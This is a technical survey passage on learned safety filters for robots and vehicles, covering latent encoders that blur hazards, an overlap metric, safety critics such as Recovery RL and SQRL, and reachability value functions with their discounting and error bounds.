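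next *x*ₛ = *Ax*ₛ + *Bu*,

with no influence from *x*ᵤ. An encoder that keeps only *x*ₛ can then predict its next latent state without error. The usual extra term, which stops an encoder from mapping every image to the same point, does not rule this out either, because *x*ₛ still varies. Toso and colleagues' remedy is to make the model work out, from the latent states at the beginning and end of a short sequence, which actions came between. The encoder then has to keep whatever the actions can change.

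Sometimes an encoder preserves the difference between safe and unsafe states but makes it very small. Hu (2026), in *The Sense Paradigm for World Models*, trained encoders on pictures of a cup that a hard push can tip over. In two-dimensional projections of the latent states, three standard training methods mixed tipped cups with upright ones. Hu's alternative method, which trains the encoder on transitions between states, put the tipped cups on a separate curve. Large general-purpose encoders have a similar problem. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) collected pairs of visibly different pictures that CLIP, an encoder trained to match pictures with captions, represents almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95). A second encoder, DINOv2, kept the same pairs well apart (below 0.6). The camera had recorded those differences, so a different encoder could recover them, and *un²CLIP* (2025) recovered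 some by retraining CLIP itself.

A filter that looks ahead with a world model can also lose information after encoding. In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect obstacles from latent states in a driving simulator. It ranked a random scene with an obstacle above a random clear one 85% of the time on latent states from real camera images, 79% after one imagined step and 71% after 15. Relying on the world model alone, the car avoided none of nine obstacles. The study used one trained model, and some of the decline may come from applying the classifier to imagined states that it never saw in training. Even so, a monitor that passes a test on current images may fail on predicted ones.

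### Measuring the overlap

We can test for this in recorded data by looking for safe actions and hazards with the same latent state. A direct count finds none, because latent states are long lists of decimals and no two recordings match exactly. Mootz and colleagues instead group similar latent states, and similar actions, into *cells*. They label each recorded action safe or hazardous by whether the recovery succeeded afterwards, so the test covers what will happen as well as what is visible now. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one hazard.

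Consider 100 safe actions and 10 hazards in three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 30 | 9 |

Cells B and C contain hazards, so the overlap is (30 + 30)/100 = 60%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and misses no hazards must block both cells, including 60% of the safe actions. If the designer tolerates missing one hazard in ten, the filter can allow cell B and block only 30% of the safe actions. Half of the safe actions blocked by the stricter filter were therefore blocked because of a single hazard, which might even be a labeling error.

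The general proof follows the same steps. Let cell *j* hold *a*ⱼ safe actions and *b*ⱼ hazards. If a filter makes one decision per cell and misses no recorded hazard, it must refuse every cell with *b*ⱼ ≥ 1. The number of safe actions it refuses is therefore at least the sum of *a*ⱼ over those cells. Dividing that sum by the total number of safe actions gives the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches this minimum, so no larger lower bound is possible.

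The overlap depends on the cell boundaries. If cell B splits into one cell with 25 safe actions and another with 5 safe actions and the hazard, the overlap drops to 35%. If A and B merge, it rises to 100%. If each cell holds only one action, it is zero for any encoder. The overlap is therefore useful for comparing encoders on the same data at the same resolution, but means little on its own. It also doesn't limit how well a trained classifier can separate safe from unsafe actions, because the classifier can make different decisions within a cell.

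### Three designs in a simulated maze

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three ways of building a filter. In their test, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with a block at a random place. The camera images show the block, while separate measurements give the ball's position and speed. The recovery is to brake. An action is a hazard if it makes the ball touch a wall or the block, either during the action or while the ball brakes afterwards.

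The simplest design leaves the world model unchanged and trains a classifier on its latent states. Another adds the safety labels to the world model's training. The last trains a separate safety encoder alongside the unchanged world model. The researchers set each filter's threshold to miss about 2% of hazards, so that the designs would differ mainly in how many safe actions they blocked.

| | Classifier on frozen world model | Labels added to world-model training | Separate safety encoder |
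|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards missed | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block missed | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending in contact | 4% | 1% | 7% |

Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision. The safety encoder prevented most of these collisions without reducing the number of goals reached. It allowed more collisions than the other two filters, but they stopped the ball before it reached most goals. All three filters brake the same way, so the differences come from their monitors.

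The filter on the frozen world model met its 2% target for missed hazards overall but missed 15% of the hazards that the block caused. To find out why, the researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same action was safe in one scene and a hazard in the other. The filter never told the two scenes apart. It refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The two latent states in a pair were typically about 100,000 times closer together than those of unrelated hazard scenes. The safety encoder's filter, using the same images, got both scenes right in 86% of the pairs.

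The world model came from Toso and colleagues and was trained to infer the actions as well as to predict. That training preserves information about what the actions can change, but the ball cannot move the block. This probably explains the loss of information about the block better than unpredictability does, because the block stays in place throughout an episode.

The evidence for the separate encoder is weaker than it looks in the table. The experiment covers one simulated task, with one training run for each of the two world models. Besides its position, the safety encoder differed from the world models in its architecture, and it learned to predict how long braking would take as well as the yes-or-no label, so it may have benefited from a more informative training signal. In the runs with the planner, the safety encoder's filter also used a different classifier from the one that produced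 the refusal figure.

The large gap in overlap remained when the researchers sorted the latent states into 50 or 200 groups instead of 100. With 200 groups, the overlap was 84–86% for the frozen world model, 78–81% with added labels and 37% for the safety encoder. The overlap did not predict small differences in the share of safe actions refused. Adding labels slightly lowered the overlap at 100 groups but slightly raised that share. Refusals also depend on how well the classifier learns. The same classifier refused 26% of safe actions when it received the full true state, including the block's position, which is more than it refused with the safety encoder.

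Adding a safety signal to an encoder's training can work better than it did in the maze. The cart-and-pole study in *Latent Safety Filters* included small encoders that were also trained to let a linear readout recover the cart's position. With this requirement, the readout's typical error fell from 13.9 cm to 0.6 cm. Without it, nearly identical latent states could correspond to one cart near the center of the track and another about 1.5 m away. The model's prediction error did not reveal this problem, and was on average slightly higher for the encoders that kept the position. These encoders received the true state instead of images, and their training signal was a position in meters, which gives more information about how close the danger is than a yes-or-no label does.

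## Learning a safety critic from past failures

A failure classifier recognizes harm that has already happened. To warn earlier, a monitor can learn from recordings which actions tend to end in failure. A *safety critic* is a network that takes a state and a proposed action and estimates the risk that failure will follow. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained such critics for simulated robots, and Thananjeyan and colleagues used the same equation in Recovery RL:

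*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c* + (1 − *c*) γ E[*Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

Here *s* is the current state, or the camera image that stands in for it, and *a* is the proposed action. The label *c* is 1 if *s* is already a failure and 0 otherwise. The next state is *s*′, and *a*′ is the action the agent takes there. E is the average over everything that could happen next, weighted by probability. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later failures count less. If the agent has already failed, the risk is 1 and the calculation ends. Otherwise, the risk is γ times the average risk one step later.

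Nobody can compute that average for a real robot, so training relies on recorded steps, each consisting of *s*, *a*, *s*′ and *c*. For each step, the critic's own estimate of the next one supplies a target

*y* = *c* + (1 − *c*) γ *Q̄*(*s*′, *a*′),

and training adjusts the network to reduce the loss ½(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *y*)². *Q̄* is a copy of the critic that changes slowly, which keeps the target from shifting with every adjustment. Suppose γ is 0.65 and a recording ends in a collision. The critic learns a risk of 1 for the collision, then 0.65 for the step before it, then 0.42 for the step before that.

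People only have to mark the failures, but the data must include some. If every recorded step has *c* = 0, a critic that outputs zero everywhere has zero loss.

### How far ahead the warning reaches

The monitor rejects an action when its estimated risk exceeds a limit ε. If failure is certain in *k* steps, applying the equation *k* times gives a risk of γ^*k*. The monitor therefore flags the action only while γ^*k* > ε, or

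*k* < ln ε / ln γ.

For one simulated navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues used γ = 0.65 and ε = 0.2. The warning reaches 3 steps ahead, since 0.65³ is 0.27, which is above ε, and 0.65⁴ is 0.18, which is below it. On their physical robot, γ = 0.55 and ε = 0.05 give 5 steps, because 0.55⁵ is 0.0503, just above ε. Their settings for the other tasks give 2 to 8 steps.

A warning 5 steps ahead would come far too late for the car that can only brake. At 20 m/s on a dry road, the car has to start reacting at least 35 m from an obstacle to stop in time. If it starts at 34 m, it hits the obstacle 2.5 seconds later, at 4 m/s. For a monitor that checks ten actions per second, that collision is 25 steps away. Five steps is only half a second, and the braking delay uses up all of it. Flagging a failure 25 steps away with ε = 0.05 requires a γ of at least 0.89.

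The monitor gives even less warning when failure isn't certain. With γ = 0.65 and ε = 0.2, it flags a 50% chance of failure two steps away (0.21) but not three steps away (0.14). A score of 0.27 can mean certain failure in three steps or a 42% chance of failure in the next step. *EigenSafe* (2025) criticizes safety critics for this kind of ambiguity, arguing that their outputs don't correspond to the actual probability of staying safe, which can make them inconsistent or too cautious.

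Raising γ makes the warning earlier, but it can also spread risk over safe states. When Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted their critics for the navigation tasks, safe and unsafe states were hard to tell apart at the largest values of γ. In the exact equation, a state from which the agent never fails has zero risk for any γ, so the spread must come from learning. The recordings probably contribute, because they show agents driving into obstacles and contain few escapes. In such a recording, a position ten steps from a wall gets a risk of 0.01 with γ = 0.65 and 0.60 with γ = 0.95.

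*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) keeps the discount but increases the penalty for later failures to offset it. The agent receives a reward of up to 1 for each safe step and a penalty of 1/(γ^*t*(1 − γ)) for failing at time step *t*. With γ = 0.9, the penalty for failing at step 20 is 82, which discounting reduces to 10 at the start of the run. The discounted rewards for the safe steps before it add up to at most 8.8, so the total is negative, as it should be for a doomed state.

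In theory, a value of zero separates safe states from those where failure is unavoidable, however distant. The researchers trained the filter in a simulator with a typical error of about 15°, then tested it on a soft silicone limb that had to stay within 30° of vertical. Because the learned values were imperfect, they had to raise the filter's threshold from 0 to 90, which kept the limb within its limits but made the filter very conservative.

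A designer can also directly set how far ahead the critic predicts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) describes a critic that predicts the probability of staying safe for the next *H* steps.

### Recovery RL

Recovery RL (2020) has people record failures on purpose before the robot starts learning its task, and filters in 2026 still use this basic arrangement. For the navigation tasks, a script placed the agent at random and drove it into the nearest obstacle. For object extraction, where a gripper pulls a red block out from among others, a script guided the gripper to the block and added random jitter nearby to topple something. The object extraction recordings contain 20,000 steps, including 363 violations, and those from the physical robot contain 6,000 steps, including 649 violations.

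The critic and a recovery policy first train on these recordings. Then the task policy begins to learn by trial and error. At each step it proposes an action, which the robot executes if the critic's estimate is no higher than ε. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses the action.

The recovery policy's only goal is to lower the critic's risk estimate. One version is a network that directly outputs a low-risk action. The other uses a learned model of the environment to plan several steps ahead and picks the sequence of actions with the lowest total risk. The critic and both policies keep learning from new experience.

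Suppose the task policy proposes pushing forward, but the recovery policy overrides it and pulls back. If the task policy learns from the executed action, it learns what pulling back does, but not that proposing a push makes no progress, so it may keep proposing the same push. Recovery RL solves this by relabeling the action in the task policy's training data, pairing the proposed push with what happened after the robot pulled back. The critic's data keep the action the robot took.

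Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five earlier methods on six simulated tasks. They scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding 1 to each count. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. On the physical robot, where they ran only one of the five methods and an unprotected agent for comparison, it scored about 3 times as high.

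These ratios exaggerate small differences in safety. A run with 100 successes and no violations scores 101, and a single violation cuts that to 50.5. The researchers also tuned γ and ε for Recovery RL and used the same values for the other methods, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

The comparison is still informative because four of the five earlier methods started with the same critic, trained on the same recordings. They used its estimates mainly to adjust the task policy's training, and none had a separate recovery policy. Most of Recovery RL's advantage therefore came from how it responded to the critic's warnings. The quality of the recovery also mattered. In object extraction, the version that plans clearly beat the earlier methods, but the version that doesn't plan did much worse. The researchers suspect that planning compensates for errors in the critic.

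Further tests in object extraction removed parts of the method one at a time. Without training on the recorded failures beforehand, the method did much worse. Freezing the critic and the recovery policy after that training did much less damage. Without relabeled actions, the task policy rarely succeeded. The method still worked well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000, but not with fewer than 1,000. If violations were as common in the smaller set as in the full one, about 18 of them were enough.

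### The risk depends on what the agent does next

Suppose the car is 40 m from the obstacle on a dry road, and the proposed action is to keep going for another tenth of a second. That takes the car to 38 m, where it can still stop. If the driver then brakes in time, the risk of the proposed action is zero. If the driver never brakes, the collision comes 20 steps after the proposal, and with γ = 0.95 the risk is 0.36. Both values are correct because the equation averages over the next action *a*′, which the two drivers choose differently.

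In training, *a*′ can be the action that came next in the recording, but then the critic learns the risk for whoever made the recording. If *a*′ instead comes from the current policy, the critic learns the risk for the current agent. However, the policy may choose an action that nobody has tried in *s*′, which leaves the critic to estimate its risk without data on that action.

Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a critic needs varied experience with plenty of failures, which the clumsy policies from early in training supply. But they note that if reckless behavior follows a cautious action in the data, the critic learns that the cautious action is dangerous.

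The method, SQRL, trains the critic on recent runs of a policy that the critic itself restricts. The agent samples several actions, discards those with a risk above ε and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the least risky one instead of switching to a separate recovery policy. The agent first practices where failures are tolerable, then learns a harder task under the critic's restrictions.

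In simulation, a four-legged robot that learned to run faster this way fell in about 5% of attempts, roughly a third as often as an unrestricted one. A robot hand that learned to rotate a cube this way dropped it less often than hands trained with any other method tested, but an unrestricted hand learned to rotate it better.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the restricted policy stays within its risk limit, but only under strong assumptions. The critic must be exact, and the practice data must cover every state and action in the later task. Every non-failure state must also have an action that can lead to another non-failure state. A car two meters from a wall at 100 km/h has no such action, so the proof excludes states where failure is unavoidable but hasn't happened yet, which are the ones a monitor most needs to detect.

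In Recovery RL, the critic estimates the risk for the whole agent, including its recovery policy, so it has to relearn the boundary of danger whenever that policy changes.

### Why critics underestimate danger

Failures are rare in most recordings and get rarer as the agent improves. In object extraction, 1.8% of the initial steps were violations, so a training batch of 1,000 steps would contain about 18. After the agent adds 80,000 safe steps, a batch would contain fewer than four. The receding-horizon critic stores safe and unsafe experience separately and trains on a chosen proportion of each. This keeps failures from becoming scarce in training, but it can also make them seem more common than they are.

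Searching for the safest action causes another error. Suppose two actions both have a true risk of 0.3, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4. The estimates are right on average, but the lower of the two is 0.2 in three cases out of four, so it averages only 0.25. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 0.2. The recursive equation then passes the error back to earlier steps.

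Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, looked for this bias in two established algorithms that keep an agent's total cost below a limit. They compared the critics' estimates with the average cost over 1,000 simulated runs and found that the estimates were consistently too low during training. A recovery policy that minimizes a critic's estimate can have the same bias, because it favors actions whose risk the critic has underestimated.

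Errors in a critic's estimates matter more for safety than for reward. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) explains that a reward critic only has to rank actions correctly, whereas a cost estimate that is too low can make an unsafe policy look acceptable. If every risk estimate is 0.2 too low, the safest action still ranks first, but the monitor compares the estimates with a fixed limit and accepts actions it should reject.

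Trial and error corrects only some of these mistakes. If the critic underestimates an action's risk, the agent tries it, sometimes fails, and the critic learns from the failure. But if the critic overestimates the risk, the filter blocks the action, so the critic gets no new evidence. An agent that learns only from fixed recordings corrects neither kind of mistake. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li and Kooij, 2026) still lists biased cost estimates and exploration that ignores cost among the main causes of violations in methods that reuse old data.

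### Making the critic more cautious

The simplest remedy is to train two critics and use the higher estimate, as Thananjeyan and colleagues do. In the example with two actions, the higher of two independent estimates is 0.4 in three cases out of four. Choosing the action with the lower result then gives an average estimate of 0.31, close to the true 0.3. For a single proposed action, however, the average is 0.35, so the monitor raises more false alarms. Two critics also help only where they disagree, and if they were trained on the same recordings, both may underestimate the same danger. *Don't Trade Off Safety* extends the idea to a larger group of critics and uses an upper bound on their estimates, so fewer policies count as safe.

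Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, changed the loss instead. Their version adds a term to the usual squared error:

α (average *Q* for recorded actions − average *Q* for the current policy's actions).

Reducing this term lowers the estimates for recorded actions and raises them for actions that the policy now prefers. The two averages cancel if the policy behaves as it did in the recordings. But if it shifts toward untried actions, their estimated risk goes up, and the weight α controls how much.

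In five simulated robot tasks, the method reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task performance. Stricter limits slowed learning. Some failures occurred even with a limit of zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The agent starts with no recorded failures, so it has to fail a few times to learn what failure is.

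Later methods apply caution more narrowly. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises cost estimates only for unsafe actions and actions unlike the recorded ones. Gao and colleagues store the unsafe states the agent has visited and add a cost to any state that resembles them. They reduce this extra cost when the estimates become too high. In their experiments, this led to far fewer violations with similar performance, but stored failures can't help the agent recognize a danger that resembles none of them.

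### Caution where the critic is unsure

Raising cost estimates too widely can also make the critic less useful for training a policy. The policy learns which way to change an action from how the estimated cost changes as the action changes. If the critic rates everything nearby as dangerous, the policy has little to learn from. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) reports that in CarGoal2, a simulated driving task, the error in the slope of the cost estimates was 0.58 for a plain critic and 1.95 for a conservative one.

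The Uncertain Safety Critic had an error of 0.10. It estimates how strongly each example would change its parameters and treats a large change as a sign of uncertainty. It adds more caution where uncertainty is high, and doubles the added caution where the predicted cost is above average. For the most uncertain examples, it builds training targets from similar examples with low uncertainty.

Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer violations. The results behind this figure show average reward and cost per run, where higher reward and lower cost are better:

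| Task | No critic | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The 40% refers to CarButton1, where the new method reduced the cost from 9.50 with no critic to 6.01, a 37% reduction. The plain critic did just as well on cost, and the conservative critic did slightly better, but the new method earned 25% more reward than the plain critic. In CarButton2, the plain critic had the lowest cost but earned only a third as much reward. The conservative critic had a higher cost than the plain one in two of these four tasks, so more cautious estimates do not guarantee safer behavior.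 Costs also varied widely, often by 2 or more in the driving tasks, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

A filter can also use the uncertainty directly, by intervening whenever the critic is unsure. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, keep the same recursive equation, but their critic outputs four numbers for each action. One gives the predicted risk. The other three, ν, α and β, describe the evidence behind it, and the uncertainty is

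β / (ν(α − 1)).

More evidence raises ν and α, which lowers the uncertainty. To check this, the researchers trained the critic on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 recordings from one region where failures occur. The uncertainty there fell with each increase in data. The recovery takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold.

They tested the filter on two simulated tasks, removing the middle block from a stack and fitting a nut onto a peg, and on a real robot arm that plugged in a USB connector. Every filter used the same recovery policy, learned from human demonstrations, so only the monitor differed. The table gives the average number of unsafe events during training:

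| Monitor | Block | Nut | USB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQRL-style critic, risk only | 220 | 358 | 35 |
| SEVI, risk only | 234 | 360 | 32 |
| SEVI, risk and uncertainty | 154 | 310 | 15 |

With both tests, SEVI had 13% to 57% fewer unsafe events than the older critic, and the robots completed their tasks more often. With the risk test alone, SEVI was no better than the older critic in simulation and only slightly better on the real arm. The improvement therefore came from also switching to the recovery when the critic was unsure. Unlike Recovery RL, which had gained mostly from a better response to the same critic, SEVI improved the monitor and left the recovery unchanged.

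Both critics became less accurate in altered surroundings. Shithil and Liu measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsafe runs a critic flags and the share of safe runs it accepts. When they changed the appearance and layout of the block task, balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.66 for the older critic and from 0.93 to 0.80 for SEVI. SEVI still missed 43% of the unsafe runs in the altered USB task and 52% in the altered nut task.

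## Computing the unsafe set by reachability analysis

A safety critic estimates how likely an agent is to fail if it behaves in a particular way. *Reachability analysis* instead computes the safety value function to determine whether any behavior could still prevent failure.

### One equation for the boundary and the recovery

Let ℓ(*s*) be the margin in state *s*, and let *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, … be the states the agent passes through, starting from *s*₀ = *s*. The safety value function is the lowest of their margins under the safest policy:

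*V*(*s*) = max over policies of min{ℓ(*s*₀), ℓ(*s*₁), ℓ(*s*₂), …}.

The agent can no longer change the present margin, only the later ones. If its next action takes it to *s*′, the best it can achieve from there is *V*(*s*′). Therefore

*V*(*s*) = min{ℓ(*s*), max over actions of *V*(*s*′)}.

When an action can have several outcomes, *V*(*s*′) stands for the average or worst value of *V* over those outcomes. The unsafe set contains the states where *V* is negative, the boundary lies where *V* = 0, and the best recovery is the action with the highest *V*(*s*′).

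For the car that can only brake, the margin is the distance to the obstacle in meters. At 40 m and 20 m/s on a dry road, full braking stops the car 5 m short, so the safety value is 5. If the car brakes now, the value stays at 5. If it drives on for a tenth of a second, it reaches 38 m and the value drops to 3, so braking is the best action. At 20 m/s, the value reaches zero at 35 m, which matches the last safe distance from the braking formula.

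A computer can find *V* by starting with the guess *V* = ℓ and repeatedly applying the equation to every state until nothing changes. For example, suppose a toy car is *p* cells from a wall and moves *v* cells toward it at every time step. Braking lowers *v* by one before the car moves, and the car has crashed when *p* is zero or less. At first, *V* is negative only for the crashed states. For cars with *v* = 3, the first pass adds *p* = 1 and *p* = 2 to the negative states, because a braking car still moves two cells. The second pass adds *p* = 3, because braking from there leads to *p* = 1 with *v* = 2, which the first pass marked as doomed. No later pass adds *p* = 4, because braking takes that car to *p* = 2 and then stops it at *p* = 1. The same passes also show how to recover, since from *p* = 4 braking leads to a safe state and keeping the speed leads to a doomed one.

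### Ranking actions and placing the boundary

This equation is the strongest theoretical objection to the claim that the boundary is harder to find than the recovery, because anyone who has *V* has both. The maximum over actions also means that computing the boundary requires comparing recoveries.

A defender of the claim can reply that *V* is never exact in practice, and that some errors in it spoil the monitor but not the choice of recovery. The agent can choose a recovery if it ranks the next states' values correctly, but to place the boundary it needs to know where those values lie relative to zero. Suppose the true values are −0.2 after braking, −0.5 after coasting and −0.6 after accelerating. If a learned function adds 0.3 to each, they become 0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. Braking still ranks first, so the recovery is unchanged, but the monitor now classifies a doomed state as safe. A monitor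 set for dry asphalt makes this kind of error on the wet road, where it overstates the value by about 25 m whatever the car does next.

*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction. In some earlier methods that trained a policy on a safety value, the value only had to rank actions roughly correctly, but deciding whether an action is safe enough requires a value with an accurate scale.

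The monitor also has to use *V* to rate whatever the task policy proposes, while the recovery mostly uses it to compare actions close to its own. In their study of filters that search for the smallest safe correction, Nakamura and colleagues point out that standard training collects experience with the recovery policy. A recovery policy for the candy bag may never grasp the bag, so the value function gets little training on the actions of a policy that does.

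The reply works only for errors that all actions share. Suppose braking has a true value of 0.1 and swerving −0.2, and the learned function underrates braking by 0.2 and overrates swerving by 0.2. Swerving now scores 0 and braking −0.1, so the recovery swerves into the failure. More generally, let *e* be the largest error in any estimate *V̂*. The action that looks best then satisfies

*V*(chosen) ≥ *V̂*(chosen) − *e* ≥ *V̂*(best) − *e* ≥ *V*(best) − 2*e*.

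In the worst case, the recovery is more fragile than the monitor. The monitor can misjudge only states whose values lie within *e* of zero, but a single choice by the recovery can be up to 2*e* worse than the best one, and the next choice can add as much loss again.

The recovery also has the least room for error near the boundary, which is where a switching filter uses it. At 45 m on the dry road, the car can do anything for half a second and still stop. At 35 m, only immediate full braking works, so the ranking of actions has to be right when few of them succeed. Whether the boundary is harder to locate than the recovery therefore depends on what the agent is unsure about. Uncertainty about friction mainly hurts the monitor, because it shifts the values of all actions in much the same way. Uncertainty about whether an obstacle is on the left or the right hurts both the monitor and the recovery,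 because it changes which action is best.

### What an exact solution costs

The grid method needs a value for every combination of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a car described by two coordinates and a heading needs a million cells (100³), and a drone described by three coordinates and three velocities needs a trillion (100⁶). At four bytes per value, the car's grid takes 4 megabytes and the drone's takes 4 terabytes, and every pass has to compare all actions in every cell. The latent states in Nakamura and colleagues' car experiment contain 544 numbers, so a grid over them would need 10¹⁰⁸⁸ cells.

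Even a small problem has to be solved again whenever the obstacles move. In Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, a grid solver took 53 to 248 milliseconds for each new arrangement around a simulated car with three state variables. (Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is the continuous-time form of the theory.)

Solving once for each obstacle and taking the lowest of the values doesn't give a good monitor for all the obstacles together, even if each value is accurate. This shortcut fails at dead ends, where a car can avoid the left wall by turning right and the right wall by turning left, so both values are positive, but it can't turn both ways at once. When Jang and Xiao tested the shortcut with nearly exact single-obstacle values, it misclassified states in every setting with several obstacles, and 1.3% of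 the runs in dead-end scenes ended in a collision.

### Why learning uses a discount, and what it costs

For larger problems, researchers train a neural network to satisfy the equation approximately. However, the equation has more than one solution. For example, if no margin is lower than −1, a function that equals −5 everywhere also satisfies it, because min{ℓ(*s*), −5} is always −5. The grid method avoids this problem by starting from *V* = ℓ, but a network starts from arbitrary values and may converge to the wrong solution.

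Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, proposed a discounted version with a single solution. Learned filters commonly use the form from Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*:

*V*(*s*) = (1 − γ) ℓ(*s*) + γ min{ℓ(*s*), max over actions of *V*(*s*′)}.

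One can read γ as the chance that the episode continues after each step. With probability 1 − γ it ends immediately, and only the present margin counts. If two guesses at *V* differ by at most *D*, applying the right-hand side to both leaves them at most γ*D* apart, since taking a minimum or maximum can't widen a gap. With γ = 0.9, 44 passes shrink any starting error to less than 1% of its original size.

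The price is optimism, because an episode that may end at any moment often ends before the crash. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure, where it is −1. Write *V*ₖ for the value *k* steps before the failure, so that *V*₀ = −1. The equation becomes

*V*ₖ = (1 − γ) + γ*V*ₖ₋₁, or 1 − *V*ₖ = γ(1 − *V*ₖ₋₁).

The gap between *V* and 1 is 2 at the failure and shrinks by a factor γ with each step back, so

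*V*ₖ = 1 − 2γ^*k*.

This value is positive once γ^*k* falls below one half. Doomed states therefore look safe when the failure is 7 or more steps away with γ = 0.9, and 69 or more steps away with γ = 0.99. The car that starts to react at 34 m, 25 steps before its collision, has a value of 0.86 with γ = 0.9 and −0.56 with γ = 0.99.

Ending an episode early can leave out low margins but can't add any, so the discount can make an unsafe state look safe but never a safe state look unsafe. In *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) note that their own discounted equation, for agents that must also reach a goal, errs on the side of caution instead.

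The formula resembles the risk γ^*k* that a safety critic assigns to a failure certain to occur in *k* steps. If every margin is either 1 or −1, substituting *V* = 1 − 2*Q* turns the critic's equation into the discounted reachability equation, except that *V* is computed for the safest next action and *Q* for the agent's actual one. An alarm at *V* = 0 is then the same as a risk limit of 0.5. Reachability therefore adds only the assumption of the best recovery when margins are yes-or-no, but it adds more when they also show how close the danger is.

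### Small residuals and large errors

During training, nobody knows the true *V*. What the computer can measure is the *residual*, the difference between the two sides of the equation when the learned function *V̂* stands on both. Let *r* be the largest residual in any state, *E* the largest error in *V̂*, and *T* the operation on the right-hand side. The true discounted value satisfies *V* = *TV*, so

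|*V̂* − *V*| ≤ |*V̂* − *TV̂*| + |*TV̂* − *TV*| ≤ *r* + γ*E*.

This holds in every state, including the one with the largest error. Hence *E* ≤ *r* + γ*E*, which gives

*E* ≤ *r*/(1 − γ).

A residual of 0.01 looks excellent, but with γ = 0.99 it allows an error of 1, half of the whole range from −1 to 1. Reducing the optimism makes this bound weaker:

| γ | Doomed states look safe from | Error allowed by a residual of 0.01 |
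|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps before failure | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 steps | 100 |

Nakamura and colleagues used γ = 0.9999 for their latent safety filters. At 15 decisions per second, 6,932 steps take nearly eight minutes, so the optimism no longer matters. But an error bound of 100 is useless for values between −1 and 1, although actual errors can be far smaller than this worst-case bound.

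Training is least likely to remove errors that successive states share. Suppose the worst margin still lies ahead, and *V̂* is 0.3 too high both now and in the best next state. With γ = 0.99, the residual is (1 − 0.99) × 0.3 = 0.003. If *V̂* is 0.3 too high now but correct in the next state, the residual is 0.3. Training therefore corrects differences in error between successive states much more strongly than the error they share, although the monitor depends on the overall level of *V̂*.

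Such an offset can't persist all the way to the failure, where the margin determines the value, but it can build up with each step back from the failure. If the residual is 0.01 at every step and the value at the failure is exact, the error 20 steps earlier can already be 0.18. This only partly supports the claim that the boundary is harder to learn, because the states that follow braking can share one offset and the states that follow swerving another, which can make the ranking wrong too.

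### Removing the optimism

*Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) applies the discount to the margins themselves. It multiplies a margin *t* steps ahead by γ^*t*, so a negative margin stays negative. The paper proves that for tasks in which the agent must reach a target safely, the sign of the value is exact for any γ between 0 and 1. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) proves a similar result.

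Distant failures still contribute little. In the example above, a failure 25 steps away would contribute −0.07 with γ = 0.9, and a small learning error could turn that positive. Another option is to look ahead for a fixed time and work backward from the end. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) does this, and its method allows a discount but doesn't need one.

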